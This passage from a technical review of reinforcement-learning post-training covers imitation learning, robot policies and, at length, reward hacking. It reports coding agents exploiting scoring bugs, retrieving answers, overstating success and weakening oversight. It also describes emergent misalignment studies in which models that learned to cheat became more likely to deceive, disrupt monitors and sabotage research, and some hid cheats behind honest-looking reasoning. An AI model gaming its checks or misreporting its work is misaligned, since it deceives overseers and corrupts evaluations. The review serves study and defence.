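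Clay and colleagues also trained and tested on the same problem, so the model may have learned only to associate this equation with 117. However, they found that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one used to raise the starting probability, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. A test on related equations would be more informative.

#### Rewards that carry no information

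The starting policy can shape the outcome even when the reward is meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that RL with random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models. Clay and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 mathematics prompts. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, scores barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another.

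OLMo 3, a model without Qwen's strong leaning towards correct mathematics, did worse still. After about 400 steps of training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores dropped by only two or three points. When it was trained with random rewards on a broad set of prompts, all three scores collapsed.

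Clay and colleagues propose that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model give its most likely answers even more often. This helps if those answers are mostly right and hurts if they aren't. They add that likely answers receive more random rewards because the model gives them more often. That can't fully explain the effect, since an algorithm that subtracts the average reward will by chance penalize likely answers as often as it reinforces them. The shift toward likely answers must come from random fluctuations that build up over many updates, or from details of the algorithm such as clipping. Either way, a higher benchmark score after RL is not enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward.

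### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Developers usually raise a policy's coverage by having it imitate demonstrations before RL. Long before language models, roboticists found a problem with leaving out RL and relying on demonstrations alone, even many of them. A policy that copies an expert learns only from situations the expert got into. A small error takes the robot into a slightly different situation, where it is more likely to make another error.

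Suppose a copied walking policy makes an error at each step with a small probability ε and never recovers from it. An error at step t spoils all the remaining steps, so over a run of T steps the expected number of bad steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t)\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

If a policy makes one error in 10,000 steps, a 20-second walk of 1,000 steps has about 50 bad steps on average. A walk twice as long has nearly 200, because the number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the walk's length.

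*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) addresses this problem with a method called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert then gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats, so the policy learns to recover from the mistakes it actually makes. If recovering takes at most u steps, the expected number of bad steps is about uεT, which grows only in proportion to the length. With u = 10, the two walks above would have about one and two bad steps. The guarantee requires an expert who can correct the learner in any situation and a learner that can fit those corrections.

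On real robots, experts often fall short of this. Dong and colleagues tested HG-DAgger, a variant in which a person decides when to take over and the policy imitates the corrections. Across eight tasks, it succeeded in an average of 22.1 of 30 attempts, compared with 20.5 for the policy trained only on demonstrations. It helped a lot with inserting a flower into a narrow opening (from 14 successes to 24) but made the pool shot much worse (from 23 to 14). A pool shot takes a quick, exact movement, and a person who grabs the controls halfway through is unlikely to demonstrate one. Dong and colleagues' own method combines human corrections with a reward for success. It succeeded in all 30 attempts on each of the eight tasks, after an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task.

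#### The same idea for text

A language model that imitates written answers has the same problem. In training it always continues a human's text, but in use it continues its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a solution, it has to write the fourth line from a kind of text that was rare in its training examples.

*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's remedy to this problem. A student model writes a response y to a prompt x, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point the student reached. Training then reduces the difference between the two models at those points:

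$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

DAgger's assumptions fit text much better than robotics. The teacher can give feedback on all 1,000 tokens of a response without getting tired or having to take over the controls, whereas an answer checker would give only one mark for the same response. However, the method requires a better model to start with, and it does little to push the student past its teacher. The teacher's feedback may also be poor after a strange opening that it would never have written.

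### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training a pretrained policy on a new task can make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL causes much less forgetting than supervised training on example answers.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For each task they used both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, with many different settings, and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept almost all of their earlier performance, while the supervised models lost much of it. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

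Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. In a small experiment, a network is shown a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the picture is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, and the picture shows a 4. RL rewards all five even digits, so it can succeed by raising each of them to 20%. The KL divergence from the starting network is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Supervised training that labels every even picture "0" also produces a network that is always right, but it raises that one digit from 10% to 100%, a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

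In the digit experiment, a curve predicting forgetting from the model's divergence from the original on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 71% for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions that real networks don't fully meet, that a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that are always right. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but the two predicted it almost equally well in the digit experiment.

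Supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the team chose labels that kept the digit network as close as possible to its starting point. Forgetting depends on where the examples come from. On the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from elsewhere caused about as much as ordinary supervised training.

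#### What the robot experiments show

Shenfeld and colleagues' evidence from robots is limited. They trained OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator, then measured how much it forgot about opening and closing drawers. RL again preserved more of the earlier skill than supervised training did. But they trained on only one task, and the supervised examples came from a different robot model, RT-1, whose movements may have been particularly different from OpenVLA's own.

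Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, ran a much broader test. They used GRPO to train a variant of OpenVLA on simulated tasks one after another, with no access to the earlier tasks. They also used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them. On a set of tasks about spatial relations, they then removed one ingredient at a time. The success rates, in per cent, were:

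| Training | Trained tasks | Tasks never trained on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 51.5 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The third row is consistent with *RL's Razor*. The last row shows that RL alone does not protect a VLA, although success on the trained tasks was also very low in that run, so some of the damage may come from unstable training rather than forgetting. Replacing the VLA with a 12-million-parameter network was just as harmful, even though Hu and colleagues had first trained the smaller network to a similar level. Protection seems to require the combination of a large pretrained model, small changes to its weights and training on its own behaviour.

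### Robots with a pretrained start

PPO and GRPO require the probability of each action under the old policy and the new one. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, so it provides these probabilities directly, as a language model does. Other VLAs, such as the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, do not. The π models are *flow-based*, which means they start with random numbers and adjust them in several small steps until they form a sequence of joint or gripper movements.

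Only the starting numbers are random, and the steps after that are fixed. Finding the probability of a finished movement requires working out which starting numbers lead to it and how much each step spreads them out or squeezes them together. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the available calculation is inaccurate with the few steps these models use.

Their solution is to add a little random noise at every step. In the simpler of their two versions, a step turns the current numbers x_k into

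$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\delta\,v_\theta(x_k,o)+\sigma\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here o is what the robot observes, v is the adjustment the network proposes, δ is the step size, ε_k is random noise and σ sets its strength. Each step is now a random draw with a known centre and spread, so its probability is easy to compute. The log-probability of the whole chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, just as the log-probability of a written response is a sum over its tokens. The algorithm uses the probability of the chain and does not need the probability of the final movement.

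The noise also makes the policy try different movements, which it needs for exploration. A small extra network learns how much noise to add, and the developers discard it after training. The other version adjusts the steps so that the noise leaves the overall distribution of movements unchanged. It also treats each step as a separate decision, which makes runs much longer. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, the policy takes ten such steps to plan 50 commands and carries out only the first five. Chen and colleagues shorten the runs by adding noise at only one randomly chosen step per plan.

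#### Success rates before and after RL

With these obstacles removed, RL has improved many VLAs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested theirs on a real robot arm. *Z-1* (2026) covers 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) covers ten simulated tasks with a model called SmolVLA. The "before" column is the success rate after supervised training, except for Hu and colleagues, where it is the rate of the model that they started from:

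| Study | Model and algorithm | Tasks | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | OpenVLA, PPO | 4 real | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | π0.5, a method for flow-based policies | 4 real | 45.9 | 66.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, GRPO | Spatial tasks, simulated | 56.9 | 81.2 |
| *Z-1* | π0.5, GRPO | 24 simulated | 67.4 | 80.6 |
| *FluxVLA Engine* | SmolVLA, PPO | 10 simulated | 66.2 | 76.2 |

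The gains are substantial, but these policies still fail in about a fifth to a third of attempts. Training for longer doesn't always help. SmolVLA reached a 76.2% success rate after 40 PPO steps but fell to 74.2% after 60. Another experiment in *FluxVLA Engine* compared 1,000 matched attempts before and after RL. After RL, 231 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures.

Shi and colleagues ran RL only in a simulator, while an extra term in the objective kept the policy close to demonstrations on the real robot. OpenVLA never opened the real drawer after supervised training, but succeeded in 35% of attempts after RL in the simulator. Coverage therefore has to exist in the environment where the policy practises, and the supervised stage had included 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task to provide it. The 35% figure comes from only 20 attempts with one trained policy, so the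 exact rate is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained policy that rarely succeeds at first if simulated attempts are plentiful. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), GRPO raised the success rate on a simulated hammer task from 10% to 96%.

#### How to use the supervised policy

A better starting policy does not always lead to a better result. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of using demonstrations when training OpenVLA with PPO. All of their runs built on a model that had already seen a small number of demonstrations. The success rates on familiar simulated scenes were:

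| Training | Simulated steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0 | 82 |
| PPO | 1 million | 75 |
| PPO | 2 million | 92 |
| PPO starting from the supervised policy | 1 million | 87 |
| PPO with a KL penalty towards the supervised policy | 1 million | 93 |

Starting from the supervised policy gave PPO a lead, but PPO then improved slowly. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the policy had fitted the demonstrations so closely that RL could not easily change it. Starting from the less specialised model and using the supervised policy as a guide worked better. The KL penalty pulled the new policy towards the guide for the first 100,000 steps, then faded out by step 300,000. This way, PPO reached about the same result in half as many steps. Some of these settings had only one or two training runs, so a difference of one point means little.

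PPO can ruin a pretrained policy if nothing anchors the policy during training. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), ordinary PPO collapsed on about half of the simulated tasks. Adding a term for imitating stored demonstrations raised average success to 93%, compared with 70% for supervised training on the same ten demonstrations and 89% for supervised training on 100.

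### What comes from text and what from pretraining

VLAs share pretraining with language models, but they act in the physical world or a simulation of it. When VLAs behave like language models during training, the shared pretraining is therefore a more likely cause than the environment.

By this test, pretraining explains why developers can use simple rewards, because a pretrained policy succeeds often enough for them to work. Hu and colleagues, *Z-1*, and Dong and colleagues all based rewards mainly on whether the robot had finished the task, much as RLVR bases them on whether an answer is right. Pretraining also explains why developers want to stay near the starting policy, since it has skills worth protecting and a policy with random weights does not.

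Language models also have advantages that come from working with text. For example, they can restart from any prefix. *Z-1* does the same with simulated robots by copying the simulator's state just before a difficult grasp and comparing several attempts from there. The state of real hardware can't be copied, so Dong and colleagues needed people to reset the scene between attempts. Because real attempts are scarce, their method also reuses old data.

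It is less clear whether GRPO is a good choice for robots. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose PPO for their VLAs partly because an earlier comparison on OpenVLA had found PPO more effective than GRPO or DPO. Hu and colleagues and *Z-1* nevertheless got large gains from GRPO. Both used simulators, where new attempts are easy to generate.

The difficulty with action probabilities depends on how a model produces its output, not on text or pretraining. OpenVLA, a robot policy, does not have it, but a language model that refined a whole passage from noise would have a similar one.

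Pretraining helps little with teaching robots to walk, because a dense reward and thousands of simulated robots already make training quick. It is more useful for picking up an unfamiliar object on request, since the robot has to understand the request and recognise the object before it can earn any reward for success.

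## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

The circling bicycle and the flipped Lego brick both earned high scores for behaviour their designers didn't want. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy does well on the proxy reward but badly on the true one. Engineers can define it more precisely when the starting policy already behaves acceptably, because they can compare the trained policy with it.

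### A definition built on a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out two gaps in the informal description of reward hacking. It doesn't distinguish a flawed proxy from a reward that was bad from the start. A policy trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but few people would call that hacking. The description also leaves undefined how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as bad.

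They fill both gaps with a *base policy*, which stands for ordinary behaviour. It could be a model of human drivers, or a language model before RL. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]>0$$

Here R̃ is the proxy reward and R is the true reward. Under the base policy, their means are m̃ and m, and their standard deviations are σ̃ and σ. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

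The two rewards may disagree completely about behaviour that the base policy never shows. This is realistic, because designers usually have ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward, and training then moves the policy away from it. But the definition misses some cases that matter for strong models. If a coding model solves twice as many problems as its base model and cheats on some of the rest, its average true reward is still higher, so by this definition it has not hacked its reward. The informal description is therefore still needed to identify individual exploits.

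### Blocked on-ramps and sudden failures

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, a policy controls a few cars among human drivers where an on-ramp joins a motorway. The designers want short journeys and reward high average speed, which is correlated with short journeys in ordinary traffic. After training, the controlled cars stop on the ramp and never merge.

If the reward is the average speed of all cars, keeping a car from merging can earn a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and have to slow to 27 to let one more car in. If it merges, all 20 cars average 27 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 metres per second, even though its driver never arrives.

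In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated problems and trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the traffic problem, small networks let a car merge from the ramp and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks blocked the ramp, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose. Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt. In the cases they tried, longer training, finer control over actions and better observations also tended to lower the true reward.

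A developer who extrapolated from tests on small agents would have missed these drops. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped much either, because it usually stayed positive even for policies that were hacking. Still, Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so their counts don't show how often such failures happen in practice. More capable agents also did better when the proxy was sound. In a video game that rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and also scored more points.

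### Pushing a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of reward hacking in language models. Because human judgements were too expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against those. The small model's score served as the proxy reward, and the large model's score, called the gold score, served as the true reward.

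As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For RL, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Unlike Pan and colleagues' agents, a larger policy did not hack more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

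Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K,\log M)}$$

where σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence from the reference policy and M is the number of comparisons. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the useful distance and raises the largest possible gain by about 40%.

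The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root rule fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiments used responses selected or reweighted from a fixed model instead of training a policy with RL. RL uses much more KL divergence for the same gain.

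### How recent models exploit their graders

Since 2025 the clearest cases of reward hacking have come from coding agents, which are usually rewarded for passing a set of tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so their cheating was not due to a misunderstanding of what users wanted.

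Telling a model not to cheat did little to reduce reward hacking in a METR test reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 70% when the model was told that the work would support Alzheimer's research, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

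Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploits by models that work with tools. The table sets the results beside three others that Rogero collected:

| Measured by | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman, May 2026 | Exploits in tasks with tools | From 0% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Attempted hacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts |
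| Cursor, a maker of coding tools, June 2026 | Solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved instead of working out, on SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions |
| Transluce, August 2026 | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in real coding sessions | Nearly 2% of sessions |

These rates have different denominators and depend heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on one benchmark, while its successor tried to cheat on most attempts at another. Task difficulty explains part of this variation. Thaman found that models that behaved well on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers and blocked the network, but nearly every model still tried to recover a solution, mostly on the hardest tasks.

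Training reinforces an attempt at reward hacking only if it succeeds, because a failed attempt earns no reward. Reward hacking can also cause harm beyond a wrong benchmark score. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

Pan and colleagues' stronger agents hacked more, but it is less clear that stronger language models do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly, so every pass is proof of cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more, although by Rogero's account the Claude models were an exception. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models generally cheated less on long programming projects. Thaman suggests that RL after pretraining is associated with higher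 exploit rates. The model with the highest rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had gone straight from pretraining to RL, but the models also differ in many other ways.

### What the KL penalty does

The usual defence in RLHF is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a prompt x, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

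The last two terms make up the penalty, and β sets its strength. The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the sum above, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

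The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Training multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and the wrong answer's stays at 0.9, so the right answer's probability is 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the right answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its probability is above 0.99.

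The smaller β seems better here, but only because the reward is correct. Now add a third response that appears once in a thousand samples and exploits a flaw in the reward model. It is worthless, but its proxy reward is 2. The probabilities, in per cent, become:

| | Wrong answer (proxy 0) | Right answer (proxy 1) | Exploit (proxy 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 3.2 |
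| β = 0.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

As the penalty weakens, the share of right answers rises and then collapses, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this same pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains it by splitting the reward into a true part and a spurious part, both of which the exponential amplifies.

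The penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits how much reward the policy can gain from a rare exploit, but it doesn't distinguish exploits from real improvements. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than stopping the training early. At any given distance from the reference policy, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

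### Penalising the states a policy reaches

The KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can miss small changes in action that add up to a very different outcome over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of automatic insulin dosing, where the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy also favours spending less on insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin each time, which barely changes its action probabilities, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

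Suppose the policy sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and lowers each one by a tenth of a standard deviation of the base policy's random variation. If that variation is normally distributed, the KL divergence is only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 per dose. Over a day, the reductions add up to 28.8 standard deviations of a single dose. The random variations largely cancel, so the daily total has a standard deviation of only √288, or about 17, in the same units. The action penalty, averaged over steps, stays at 0.005 even though the daily total has shifted by more than one standard deviation.

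Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared):

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\frac{\text{frequency under the new policy}}{\text{frequency under the base policy}}-1\right]$$

If a situation is 1,000 times as common under the trained policy as under the base policy, each visit to it adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence, which uses the logarithm of that ratio, but 999 to the χ² divergence. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

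With this measure, they prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let Δ be the gain in true reward over the base policy and Δ̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If the policy moved further for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the limit is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement. The limit is useful only if somebody can estimate r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

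#### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better throughout:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
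| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Penalty on states, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Penalty on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
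| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. Penalising actions helped in RLHF and in traffic, but made no real difference in the pandemic simulator and left glucose control slightly worse than the base policy. A χ² penalty on both states and actions closed about 86% of the gap in glucose control between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty closed less than half of the corresponding gap.

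These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength based on the true reward it produced. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would need a proxy less. In RLHF, the true reward was the score from a larger reward model, and the advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between runs.

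#### Why single responses are different

The RLHF column has no separate results for states because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. On the bandit view, the only state is the prompt. The policy can't change how often a prompt appears, so the frequency of a prompt together with a response is

$$p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

Dividing the new policy's frequency by the base policy's cancels p(x) and leaves only the ratio of response probabilities, so comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions.

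When each token is treated as an action, comparing policies by the states they visit still agrees with comparing them by their action probabilities if both comparisons use the KL divergence. Exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so any change in the states is fully reflected in the action probabilities.

Both arguments fail for a language model that acts as an agent. A search engine or a user supplies part of the next state, and different sequences of commands can lead to the same files on disk. An agent can therefore run two harmless commands in a new order without changing the outcome. Another agent may become only slightly more willing to open the grader's files, yet over hundreds of steps this can lead it to states the base policy almost never reached. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, there is an environment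 in which the penalised score goes up while the true reward goes down.

But state penalties are harder to use, because nobody can list all the states of a computer. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They then estimate the frequency ratio from its output. They didn't test this on agents that use tools, where the discriminator would have to compare whole transcripts or file systems.

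#### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but assume less about the true reward. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With all rewards in standard deviations, this amounts to maximising

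$$r\,\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}$$

The penalty now excludes the part of the change that the proxy gain required. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.44, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and RLHF tasks, this method had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and similar true rewards. Some of the worst-case improvement is expected, since the method trains on that reward. The more practical finding is that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained their discriminator too little, so their policies still spent time in states that the base policy never visits. Training the discriminator more reduced this a lot, even with the older objective.

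There is still no principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and settled on ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The theory also sets no limit on how bad an unvisited state can be. The researchers excluded runs that reached such states from the worst-case scores and separately reported how common those states were.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

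A walking policy that exploits its reward usually just walks badly, because the network has no other skills that the exploit could affect. A language model uses the same weights to write code, give advice and report on its own work, so what it learns from cheating on tests can change how it behaves elsewhere.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with RL on tasks where the cheats worked. According to Rogero, the models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from cheating to other harmful behavior *emergent misalignment*.

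Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used about 70,000 invented documents and programming problems that could be cheated in three ways. The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for using the required format. After training, they measured misbehaviour with six evaluations unrelated to the training problems.

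Both Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents alone, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. The percentages of misaligned responses after RL were:

| Model | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague test | Monitor Disruption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

The effect was uneven across tests. In the first run, the Frame Colleague test alone accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same training but no working cheats. The increase was clear for Olmo 32B but less certain for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also come to misbehave more. In Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, training on the documents about cheating raised the average before any RL, which MacDiarmid and colleagues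 had not found. Some of the apparent effect of learning to cheat may therefore come from those documents.

All four models also learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats and prohibited them. In that case, misbehaviour rose mainly on the same two tests, and hardly at all for the larger GPT-OSS model. The two studies show that learning to hack can lead to other misbehaviour, but the replication gives no reason to expect this every time, or equally strongly in every model.

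#### Attempts to stop the spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried ordinary RLHF after the model had learned to cheat. According to Rogero, this removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only chats would have missed the misbehaviour that remained.

*Inoculation prompting* worked better. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheats, but because it has permission, training doesn't reward it for breaking instructions. Why this works is poorly understood, and Rogero notes that later research has found gaps. A reader pointed out that in Golechha and colleagues' replication, telling models to go ahead and hack had led to the highest average misbehaviour, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues replied that their rates were too low and uncertain to support much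 of a conclusion.

In the replication, Olmo 32B usually mentioned the cheat in its written reasoning when there was no KL penalty. With β = 0.02, it more often worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted the cheat anyway. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so the model incurs a smaller penalty if it keeps a long stretch of reasoning close to the reference policy's and changes only the short piece of code that earns the reward. If this pattern holds more widely, a penalty meant to limit hacking could make it harder to notice.

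### Signs to watch for during training

The plainest sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while independent judgements stall or fall. This requires a judge that plays no part in training, because any score that developers optimise becomes a proxy itself. It should also be a careful judge, since hurried readers can prefer convincing wrong answers. Other signs can point to a problem earlier or in places where judgements are scarce:

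| Sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
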